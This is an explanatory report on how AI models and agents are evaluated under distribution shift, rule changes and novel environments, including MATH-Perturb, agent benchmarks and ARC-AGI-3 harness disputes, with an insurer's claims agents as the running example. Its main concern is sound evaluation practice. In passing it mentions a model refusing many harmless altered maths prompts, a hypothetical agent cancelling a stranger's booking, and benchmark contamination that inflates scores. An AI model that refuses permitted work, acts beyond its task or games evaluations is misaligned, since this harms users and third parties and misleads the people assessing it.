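Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models in 213 conditions. A model's resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise, was at best a weak guide to how it coped with naturally different pictures. Only training on more varied data helped with several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always help. The insurer should expect a similar gap between a system's performance on rule changes that its testers invent and its performance on those that a legislature passes.

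### How straight is the line?

Effective robustness is informative only if accuracy on the ordinary test predicts accuracy on the changed test fairly well. In 2021, the evidence that it does looked very strong. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models and compared the two accuracies, also on a stretched scale. A straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation between models on several re-collected versions of standard picture sets, and for 98% on satellite images from later years. Models of different designs, sizes and lengths of training mostly fell on the same line. The tissue images in Camelyon17 were an exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 95% down to about 50%, which is chance level, on slides from a new hospital.

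Researchers have since found exceptions beyond the inverse correlations that Teney and colleagues reported. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data and irrelevant features together can make the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped curve instead of a line when models can exploit a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't a reason for it.

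The Stanford study of over 500 image models, which CSET summarises, is harder to reconcile with the line. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, by Corso (2023), one of the study's researchers, reports very little correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift after adjusting for training technique. Miller and colleagues had found a line on two of the three datasets. The adjustment may explain part of the difference, since a trend that is obvious across very different models can disappear among similar ones.

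The results of Shijue Huang and colleagues show this in current language models. They do not calculate effective robustness, but their published scores are enough to do so. A straight line through the 20 pairs of scores (β(x) = 0.57x + 1.4, in points) accounts for 94% of the variation in performance just after a change. Qwen3.5-9B, which looked good by its ratio, is about 1 point below the line. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are between 2 and 3 points above it, GPT-6 Astra is nearly 4 below and GPT-5.5 is 9 below. But much of the fit comes from a few very weak models. Among the 15 models that average more than 60 points, the ones a buyer would consider, a straight line accounts for only 45% of the variation. Each model's score after a change is also based on just 26 changes, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could be luck.

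*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that where the line holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line. An evaluator can therefore estimate accuracy on new cases without knowing the right answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* finds that this estimate goes wrong when models share a spurious pattern. For example, two claims agents that both rely on last year's payouts will agree on the same wrong answers.

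### Changes that leave the right answer alone

Many tests measure robustness by changing the wording or layout of a task but not its answer, as Rabanser and colleagues do with their paraphrases. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, doubt that robustness needs much separate measurement. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, presented each question in 24 ways that kept its meaning, and counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across nine models, task performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On film reviews, for example, the models were correct 95% to 97% of the time and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the questions. If their errors had been random and independent, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%.

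If this holds generally, an insurer could infer from a high enough score on ordinary claims that a system will also handle reworded ones reliably. But the same data contain exceptions. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored one point apart on a reading test, but the larger one answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed commercial models because of the cost. They also caution that their conclusions may not apply when the meaning changes, so the study is no reason to skip a test with a payout cap.

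Stranger changes cause larger losses in some models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes, including ciphers and reversed text, to problems from a mathematics competition. Frontier models mostly coped, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Openly released models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The test is unlike ordinary use, since few customers write in cipher. Evaluators should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because they are different kinds of failure.

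*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such changes in a standard way, cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. An earlier study found a near-perfect rank correlation when it paraphrased questions for 47 models. Both findings can be true, because neighbours in a long list can swap places without changing its overall order much. The swaps matter to an insurer choosing between two similar agents.

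Some tests add irrelevant material that the system should ignore. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading passage to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, and accuracy across 38 models fell from 62.2% to 49.1%. The models' answers remained about as consistent over five rounds of testing as before, so an evaluator who only repeated the questions would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

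Some changes remove help that the model had relied on. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical questions with and without the multiple-choice options. The correct diagnosis was the same either way, but average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. If every question had four options and models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, a model that knew 76.4% of the answers would score 82.3%, so guessing would account for only about 6 of the 31 points lost. But models can also use the options to rule out bad answers, and some questions may have several defensible answers without them, so the drop doesn't measure only missing knowledge. The version without options is still closer to medical practice, where patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses.

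### Changes that alter the right answer

A change to a familiar task tests competence if the agent's old method now gives the wrong answer, as when a tester adds a payout cap to a claim. Doubling the repair bill doesn't test competence, even though it changes the correct payout, because familiar claims already vary like this and the agent can calculate the payout the same way as before.

Early tests of language models mixed these changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates so testers could insert new numbers or extra clauses. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that simple changes like these led to performance drops of more than 60%. These drops are mostly evidence about robustness, because new numbers don't change the method a problem requires, and an irrelevant clause changes neither the method nor the answer.

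Wu and colleagues came closer to testing a rule change in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) counts 11 such tasks and lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among the models tested. The models did much worse than under the usual assumptions, though generally better than chance. Wu and colleagues checked separately whether each model had understood the new assumption. GPT-4 usually had, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its drop in performance.

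In *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang, Jiacheng Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of changing a problem's answer from the effect of changing the method needed to solve it. Twelve doctoral students wrote two slightly edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions had a new answer, but the original method still worked on the simple version and not on the hard one. The table shows the accuracy of three of the 18 models tested.

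| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Hard divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 0.59 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 0.58 |

The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini did not fall under the simple edit but fell about 16 points under the hard one, so a test that only changed the numbers would not have revealed the problem. The last column shows the flaw in the ratio again. GPT-4o solved five times as many hard problems as MAmmoTH2-8B but kept almost the same share of its accuracy. After the simple edit, MAmmoTH2-8B had a ratio of 1.39.

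In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to speak. The probability that the three sit together is 1/12. In the hard version, the speakers have an order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The probability is then 1/36, because the second speaker must have the middle of the three seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

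The hard versions may lower accuracy partly because they are harder. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the edits make the problems somewhat more complex, and Kaixuan Huang and colleagues intended them to require more skill. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show how many errors come from using a method that no longer applies. Reading the wrong answers gives a rough estimate. The researchers attributed 40% of 20 errors by o1-mini to memorised methods or assumptions, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was 25%. With so few errors, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds. Some of the failures do seem to come from using the old method, but the drop in accuracy overstates how many.

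The researchers also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard version, because the model copied the original method. Claims agents that look up similar past cases before deciding could make the same mistake after a rule change.

The same objection arises with medical questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Accuracy fell least for DeepSeek-R1 (from 92.6% to 83.8%) and o3-mini (from 95.6% to 79.4%), which both write out long reasoning before they answer. The four other models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, with Llama-3.3-70B falling from 80.9% to 42.6%. In *Reassessing High-Performing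 LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), accuracy also fell substantially for almost every model when no listed answer was correct.

Choosing "none" requires confidence that every listed option is wrong, whereas someone can recognise the best of five options without being sure that the other four are wrong. A model that reasons could therefore do worse on the version with "none" as the answer, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both because the clinical reasoning is the same. Doctors might lose accuracy too, but the study did not test any.

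In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested physicians as well as language models. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to one answer but a decisive fact rules it out. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which normally suggests a possible brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before. The questions are new and have no unaltered versions for comparison, so the study cannot show how much the added facts lowered either group's accuracy. But the physicians faced the same difficulty, so difficulty alone does not explain the 14-point gap.

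Physicians scored 66% on questions meant to be reasonable for a medical graduate, which might mean that some questions were ambiguous. Kim and colleagues examined the 20 that most of the physicians got wrong. Over 15 runs of each, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% and consistently wrong on 40%. They argue that flawed questions would have made the model's answers vary. That is a reasonable argument about ambiguous questions but not about wrong answer keys, which would make a sound model look consistently wrong. They also read the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 clearly missed and found no systematic flaw, which is better evidence. Wrong keys are still a real risk, and *PolicyBank* reports that some of the faulty keys in τ-bench contradict the written policies.

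Whether people also do badly when a task changes matters more for comparing their reasoning with a model's than for judging the consequences of the model's mistakes. If doctors lose as much accuracy as a model, the result is no evidence that the model reasons less flexibly than they do. But if an insurer's AI agent overpays a tenth of its claims after a rule change, the insurer still has to recover the money, even if its clerks would have made the same mistakes.

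### Agents whose surroundings change midway

Exam questions include the changed facts, but a claims agent may have to discover that a rule has changed. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (July 2026) reported that existing tests did not cover whether agents adapt to a changed tool while their memories still describe the old one. It proposed scoring agents on how quickly they adapt and whether they keep their other abilities, as well as on whether their answers are correct.

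Shijue Huang and colleagues built 18 simulated applications, including ticket sales, course registration and emergency dispatch, with 352 tasks arranged in series of 16 to 32. An agent could keep notes from one task to the next. At 26 points the researchers changed, without notice, a rule, a permission, the location of a resource, the available stock or which tools worked. Agents could discover each change by using their tools, but a limited budget kept them from rechecking everything.

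GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 points over all tasks and 42.1 on the first task affected by a change. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 75.0 and 46.8. No model exceeded 50.4 on the first affected tasks. The agents do recover, but they are slow to replace outdated information. When an agent's notes had been correct before a change, they contained 21% of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The notes kept about 90% of the information that was still valid throughout. Part of the delay may be due to the tasks, because some did not reveal the new information straight away.

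To check whether the affected tasks were simply harder, the researchers ran every series a second time and wiped the agent's notes after each task. If an affected task is harder, the agent without notes should also do worse on it. Changes to the available tools cut the advantage of having notes by about 37 points, and changes to the structure of resources cut it by 36. By the fourth affected task, the advantage had almost fully returned after structural changes but was still nearly 9 points short after tool changes. This control helps, but even the best models averaged only about 26 points without notes, so those scores had little room to fall.

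*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the customer's goal fixed and changes the tools an agent needs to achieve it. Over six versions of a large collection of services in 42 fields, it renames some tools, splits or merges others, and withdraws some of the old ones, always leaving a way to complete each task. The test falls between robustness and competence because the agent must reach the same result by different steps. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.3% of the tasks.

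That figure doesn't show that the changes caused the other 57.7% to fail. The collection is large and some of its descriptions are wrong or out of date, so agents would struggle even if nothing changed. On average, the Codex system retrieved about 90% of the tools a task required, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. The scoring is also lenient in counting a task as a success if the agent makes every required change to the database, even if it also makes unwanted ones. For example, an agent that refunded the right customer but also cancelled a stranger's booking would pass.

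### When the test leaks

Publishing a test makes it less useful, because its questions can end up in the training data of later models. If a model has seen the original questions, it scores too high on them, and the drop in accuracy on the altered versions looks larger than it is. Training on the altered versions makes the drop look too small.

*MATH-Perturb* contains a clear example of the inflated drop. It takes its problems from a published training set and a separate test set. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training-set problems but only 5.2% of the original test-set problems. After the simple edit, it solved between 7% and 8% of both. Its accuracy rose slightly on the test-set problems, so the overall fall from 21.2% to 7.5% came entirely from the training-set problems and overstates the model's sensitivity to new numbers. *Measuring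 Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) likewise cites work that controlled for leaks and attributed part of the drop on altered mathematics problems to memorisation.

A leak of altered questions is harder to spot because it produces the high scores testers hope for. Templates like those of *GSM-Symbolic* give some protection, since testers can keep generating new numbers. But a model that has practised on a template may have learned the one method the template requires. If a vendor has trained an agent on a thousand invented payout caps, changing the amount of the cap won't show the insurer how the agent would handle a new exclusion.

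An insurer can avoid much of this because it never has to publish its test. It can write its own exclusions and caps and decide on the morning of the test which claims they apply to. It can also include some changes that don't affect the payout, to catch an agent that treats every unfamiliar document as a new rule. It should check what the vendor does with the test claims, because a vendor that keeps them could train its next agent on them.

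## Tests in unfamiliar environments

A new payout cap changes a job the agent already knows. A harder test puts the agent in an unfamiliar environment, where it has to find out by acting which rules apply and sometimes even what the goal is. Its score depends on how much practice it has had by the time of the test.

### Measuring how a system learns

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), argue that reliability in a specified range of situations is enough for a specialised system but not for a general-purpose one. A general-purpose system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, so they want evaluators to measure how it changes with experience. They complain that most tests measure performance at a single moment. Among the quantities they propose are:

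- Performance over training time, which is how well the system does a task after a given amount of practice.
- Time to a set level, which is how much practice it needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy.
- Transfer, which is how practice on one task affects performance on another.
- Retention, which is how much of an old ability survives when the system learns something new.

Suppose the insurer starts selling pet insurance and tries out two new agents, C and D. After each claim, a clerk tells the agent the correct payout.

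| Pet claims handled so far | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 50 | 75% | 64% |
| 100 | 78% | 78% |
| 200 | 80% | 91% |
| 400 | 80% | 96% |

Agent C's learning curve starts high and soon flattens. Agent D's starts low, climbs steeply and crosses agent C's at 100 claims. In a test at that point, both agents would score 78% and seem equally good. Agent C would score 30 points higher in a test on the first day, and agent D would score 16 points higher in a test after 400 claims. Agent D reaches 90% after about 190 claims, and agent C shows no sign of reaching that level.

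Like Legg and Hutter's explorer, agent D does worse while it learns. If accuracy changes evenly between the rows of the table, agent D will have made more mistakes in total than agent C until about the 260th claim. Agent C is therefore the better choice for an insurer that expects only 150 pet claims before the rules change again.

Transfer can be measured by the practice saved on the new task or by the practice saved in total. Suppose agent D, which needed 190 pet claims to reach 90%, would need only 60 if it had first practised on 100 horse claims. That would save 130 pet claims, but only 30 claims in total. Bieger and colleagues define both measures and recommend the total for deciding whether to teach a task in stages. Transfer can also be negative, for instance if what agent D learned about horses is wrong for cats. To measure retention, the insurer would give agent D some water damage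 claims again after the pet claims and check whether it still handled them as well as before.

Bieger and colleagues offer definitions but no experiments. They also admit that a good test needs a theory of how tasks differ, and that no such theory exists yet.

### Novelty without warning

Agents C and D know that pet insurance is new to them, but many changes come without warning. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a research programme called SAIL-ON to study such changes. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's aim as building AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in novel situations, which military uses would require. SAIL-ON defines novelty relative to the agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles built on SAIL-ON's ideas, a situation is novel if it violates an explicit or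 implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world.

A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The drone in the greenhouse would be a new object, and the payout cap a new rule. Other researchers point out that a novelty's level is a poor guide to how hard it is to handle. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) criticizes existing theories of novelty for leaving out the complexity of the surroundings, and a new object is presumably easier to deal with on a game board than in a city street.

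Researchers in this field score three abilities separately. Detection is noticing that something has changed, characterisation is working out what has changed, and accommodation is performing well despite the change. An agent can fail at any of them. A claims agent might notice that payouts no longer match its expectations without working out that they are now capped, or it might identify the cap and still pay the old amount.

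*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) applies this to a simulated mission. An agent scores 1 if it detects and characterises the novelty and completes the mission, 0.5 if it understands the novelty only well enough to justify calling the mission off, and 0 if it fails. Giving half marks for stopping is a good idea, and the insurer could do the same for an agent that passes the drone claim to a person. Bieger and colleagues had similarly pointed out that a performance of zero may mean the system has broken down or that it sensibly decided to stop. But the three-point scale has no separate score for an agent that notices the novelty and fails anyway, or for one that completes the mission without noticing it. The paper therefore adds other measures, including the share of trials in which the agent correctly detects novelty, how many instances it needs to do so, and how well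 it performs afterwards.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) shows how an agent that plays Monopoly can detect changes to the game. SAIL-ON's evaluators made the changes without telling the agent's developers what they were. The agent stores the values it expects for rents, dice and other features, and updates them when the game doesn't match. It can read some values directly from the state of the game, but it learns others only by taking an action, such as selling a property, and seeing what happens.

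The dice show why detection takes time. The agent treats its initial expectation as if it had already seen some rolls, and then adds the real ones. Its estimate of the chance of a given face is:

(n + m) / (N + 6m)

Here n is how often the face has come up in N real rolls, and m is the number of imaginary earlier rolls credited to each face. Suppose m is 10 and a loaded die comes up six in 30 of 60 rolls. The agent's estimate for six rises from one sixth to 40/120, or one third, which is still well below the observed rate of one half. A larger m makes the agent less likely to mistake a lucky streak for a loaded die, but slower to recognise a loaded die.

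This agent can notice changes only in the features it tracks. Loaded dice are new to the agent, but its developers had anticipated them. If the evaluators had let two players merge their companies, the agent would probably have missed the change.

Learning something new can also make a system worse at what it already knew. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (2023) reports an experiment in authorship attribution, or working out who wrote a text. The researchers retrained a program that knew some authors so that it would recognise new ones too, and varied the number of novelties from 1,000 to 10,000. The scores below, out of 100, combine how often the program is right when it names an author with the share of that author's texts it finds.

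| Novelties | Known authors | New authors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.6 | 4.0 | 22.2 |
| 5,000 | 31.6 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| 9,000 | 11.6 | 57.2 | 43.7 |

Between 5,000 and 9,000 novelties, the overall score hardly changes, although the program gets much better at new authors and much worse at known ones. It found about 20% of the known authors' texts at 5,000 novelties, but only about 7% at 9,000. The program is too old and too weak for these results to be strong evidence about current agents. But they show that retention needs its own score, since an insurer who looked only at the overall score would think nothing had changed.

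### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games for testing AI models. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

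The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the games' designers tried to keep them new. They avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would not help. They also compared games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people solved each one, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

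The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. For each level that the agent completes, the score is:

S = (h / a)²

- h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.
- a is the number of actions the agent took.

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The full formula also limits the credit an agent can get for beating the baseline.

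For example, suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent completes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 40 and level 3 in 80, then gets stuck on level 4. Its scores for the first three levels are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%, even though it completed three of the five levels.

The count starts at the agent's first contact with the game, so it covers both exploring and solving, which makes it a version of Bieger and colleagues' time to a set level. Cautious exploration lowers the score sharply. An agent that takes ten extra actions to investigate a ten-action level gets only a quarter of the credit. The foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Thinking does not affect the score, because only actions in the game count. The score does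 not measure retention, because agents do not go back to old games after learning new ones.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score when the benchmark was released in March. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the provider-neutral conditions used for every model and 99.9% under conditions designed for OpenAI's models. In one run under the OpenAI-specific conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

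ARC Prize expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could complete the games. Instead, it found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game. If so, the model's learning curve looks more like a step than like agent D's gradual climb.

The comparison with people counts only actions and leaves out cost. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

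### Does the competence belong to the model?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
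|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

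OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July, before Astra's release. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says its products use both settings. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the complaint is reasonable because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking.

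ARC Prize replies that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a truly general system should manage with it. The harness also gives every developer's model the same conditions, but it partly tests how well a model takes notes. That may explain why, in the table, Astra does twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does not reason privately may write more of its working in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

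Other harnesses provide more than memory. A team at Duke University built one for Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another game it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that results from a harness built for particular games are weak evidence of how a model will handle unseen ones. The Provider Adapter's results are stronger evidence, because it worked on nearly all of the 55 semi-private games, which the public cannot play.

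Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from its official 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's own harness. The two figures may not come from the same games. *Schema* (2026) notes that the private sets are not available for general academic use, so outsiders normally test on the 25 public games, which are easier. Several systems can complete those games. An entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and a program the foundation released, which only replays human moves, both score 100% on them.

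As with prompts, how much credit the model deserves depends on what the harness contributes. The model still has to discover the rules if the harness only lets it remember its own reasoning, but if the harness contains strategies for this kind of game, the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software unavailable to rival developers. That is a good reason not to rank Astra against other models by its 99.9% score, but it isn't evidence that the software solved the games.

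ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict where the guards would go. Astra devised these programs itself, but the human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

An insurer buys the model and its software together, so a score on the Provider Adapter is a better guide for it than a score on the standard harness, provided that the product keeps the model's reasoning in the same way as the adapter does.

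### Surroundings that change by themselves

In ARC-AGI-3, nothing changes between the player's moves, and a player knows when a new game begins. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, is closer to office work in that its simulated environments change independently of what the agent does (*Gaia2*, 2026). An earlier report on the project, *ARE* (2025), describes 800 human-written scenarios set in ten simulated worlds, each with 101 tools for tasks such as email and shopping.

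One category of tasks is called adaptability. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which uses Gaia2 to test its own method, defines it as adjusting a task already under way when the user sends an update or an event changes what is required. For example, an agent might be arranging a lunch for four when one guest emails to say she can only come in the evening. If the agent still books the table for noon, it fails, even though it has followed its original instructions. Such a task tests competence because the right action changes partway through.

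However, an agent that reads its email will learn of the change from a message like this. In the simulated applications of Shijue Huang and colleagues, where changes came without notice, GPT-6 Astra scored below 50% on the first affected tasks, although it had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. The two scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that an ARC-AGI-3 player has no old notes about the game to mislead it. Noticing that a familiar task has changed is a different skill from learning a new one quickly, and a claims agent needs both.

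### When a kind of novelty becomes familiar

Developers have known the type of game used in ARC-AGI-3 since March 2026, so they can write thousands of similar games and train their models on them. A model trained this way could do well on games it has never seen without being any better at coping with a new statute.

The foundation believes that something like this happened to its earlier puzzles, in which a system has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Testers gave the puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to green and magenta, the colours that the puzzles use for those numbers. This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of the score came from that. The foundation also describes how a developer could have a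 model practise on millions of puzzles by inventing them, checking its own solutions and training on the successful ones.

The usual defence is to hide the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept back 110, which it made harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the hidden games are "semi-private", for testing models over the internet, and the other half are for a competition with prize money. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the limits for the hidden competition games as one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one of the prizewinners found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the ranking on the hidden ones. This suggests that the hidden games measure something that results on the public ones don't.

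Hiding the games prevents a developer from training on the answers, but not from training on similar games. The semi-private games are also not completely hidden, because the foundation has to send them to a developer's computers to test the developer's model. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, and says it tries to discount gains from preparation aimed at ARC-AGI-3 on its official leaderboard. It can refuse to use a special harness, but it would find it much harder to tell what a company had trained a model on.

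Replacing the games with new ones of the same type would reveal a leak. If a model scored 95% on the old hidden games and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty, it had probably seen the old ones. But if it had trained on games of that type, it might do equally well on both sets. Only a different type of test would expose that, and the foundation is already considering what its next test should measure. OpenAI cites one such test, which it did not design. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is encouraging, although the game is a sequel and the training data may have included a great deal about its predecessor.

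A model that has practised on thousands of games with hidden rules may really be better at discovering hidden rules, so from a buyer's point of view such training isn't cheating. But as with the agent whose vendor had prepared it for 17 rule changes, the model's score is poor evidence of how it would handle changes that nobody prepared it for. The first scores on a new type of test are the most useful for that purpose, because developers have had no time to train for it. On ARC-AGI-3, though, the first scores were below 1%, and some of the models may have done badly partly because they had no access to their earlier reasoning.

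## Estimating ability from what tasks demand

Evaluators who rely on new types of test have to keep inventing them, because developers soon start training for the old ones. The alternative is to estimate a system's abilities and use those estimates to predict how it will do on tasks it has not yet tried.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hernández-Orallo calls this ability-oriented evaluation. He contrasts it with task-oriented evaluation, which measures performance on particular tasks, and argues that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. Computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, using a completely different method. Robots had cleaned floors for years when he was writing, but none could properly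 clean a table with things on it.

Testing people on one task is often enough. An employer who gives a lorry driver a driving test can assume that the driver will also understand instructions. Nobody can assume that about a machine, because when two abilities go together in people, software may have one without the other. Hernández-Orallo therefore uses a list of 14 abilities, including planning, navigation and logical reasoning, that he drew up with Karina Vold. They counted two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

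He also distinguishes abilities from skills. Programming in Python is a skill, and people need more general abilities to acquire it. Similarly, settling water damage claims is a skill that draws on abilities such as reading a policy and picking out the relevant facts, which an agent would also need for the drone in the greenhouse. An insurer that could measure those abilities would have some basis for predicting how an agent will handle future claims.

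### One curve, two numbers

A simple way to turn an ability into a prediction is a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − demand)))

- Ability and demand are numbers on the same scale.
- a is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as demand rises.

A system's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a system with an ability of 3 fails half of all tasks at level 3.

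The table compares two systems that both have an ability of 3.

| Demand | Success with a = 1.5 | Success with a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 82% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 18% | 5% |

The ability indicates how demanding a task a system can handle, while the whole curve also shows how reliably it succeeds at less demanding tasks. Although both systems have the same ability, an insurer that needs 99% success could use the first only for tasks with a demand of up to about 0, and the second for tasks with a demand of up to about 1.5. METR's 50% and 80% horizons are two points on such a curve, with task length as the demand.

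However, two numbers cannot describe every kind of unreliability. The curve always approaches 100% as demand falls, but an agent that fails on 5% of all claims because its tools crash will never do better than 95%, however easy the claims are. Some psychologists add a third number, for inattention, to allow for such slips. Like any average, the curve also can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random.

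Psychologists use curves like this to analyse exams, an approach known as item response theory. They usually estimate the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from a table of who answered what correctly. This has two drawbacks for AI. The estimates depend on which systems and questions are in the table, much as effective robustness depends on the choice of peers. The standard models also cannot predict success on a question that nobody has attempted, because that requires working out the demand from the question itself.

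### Rating what a question demands

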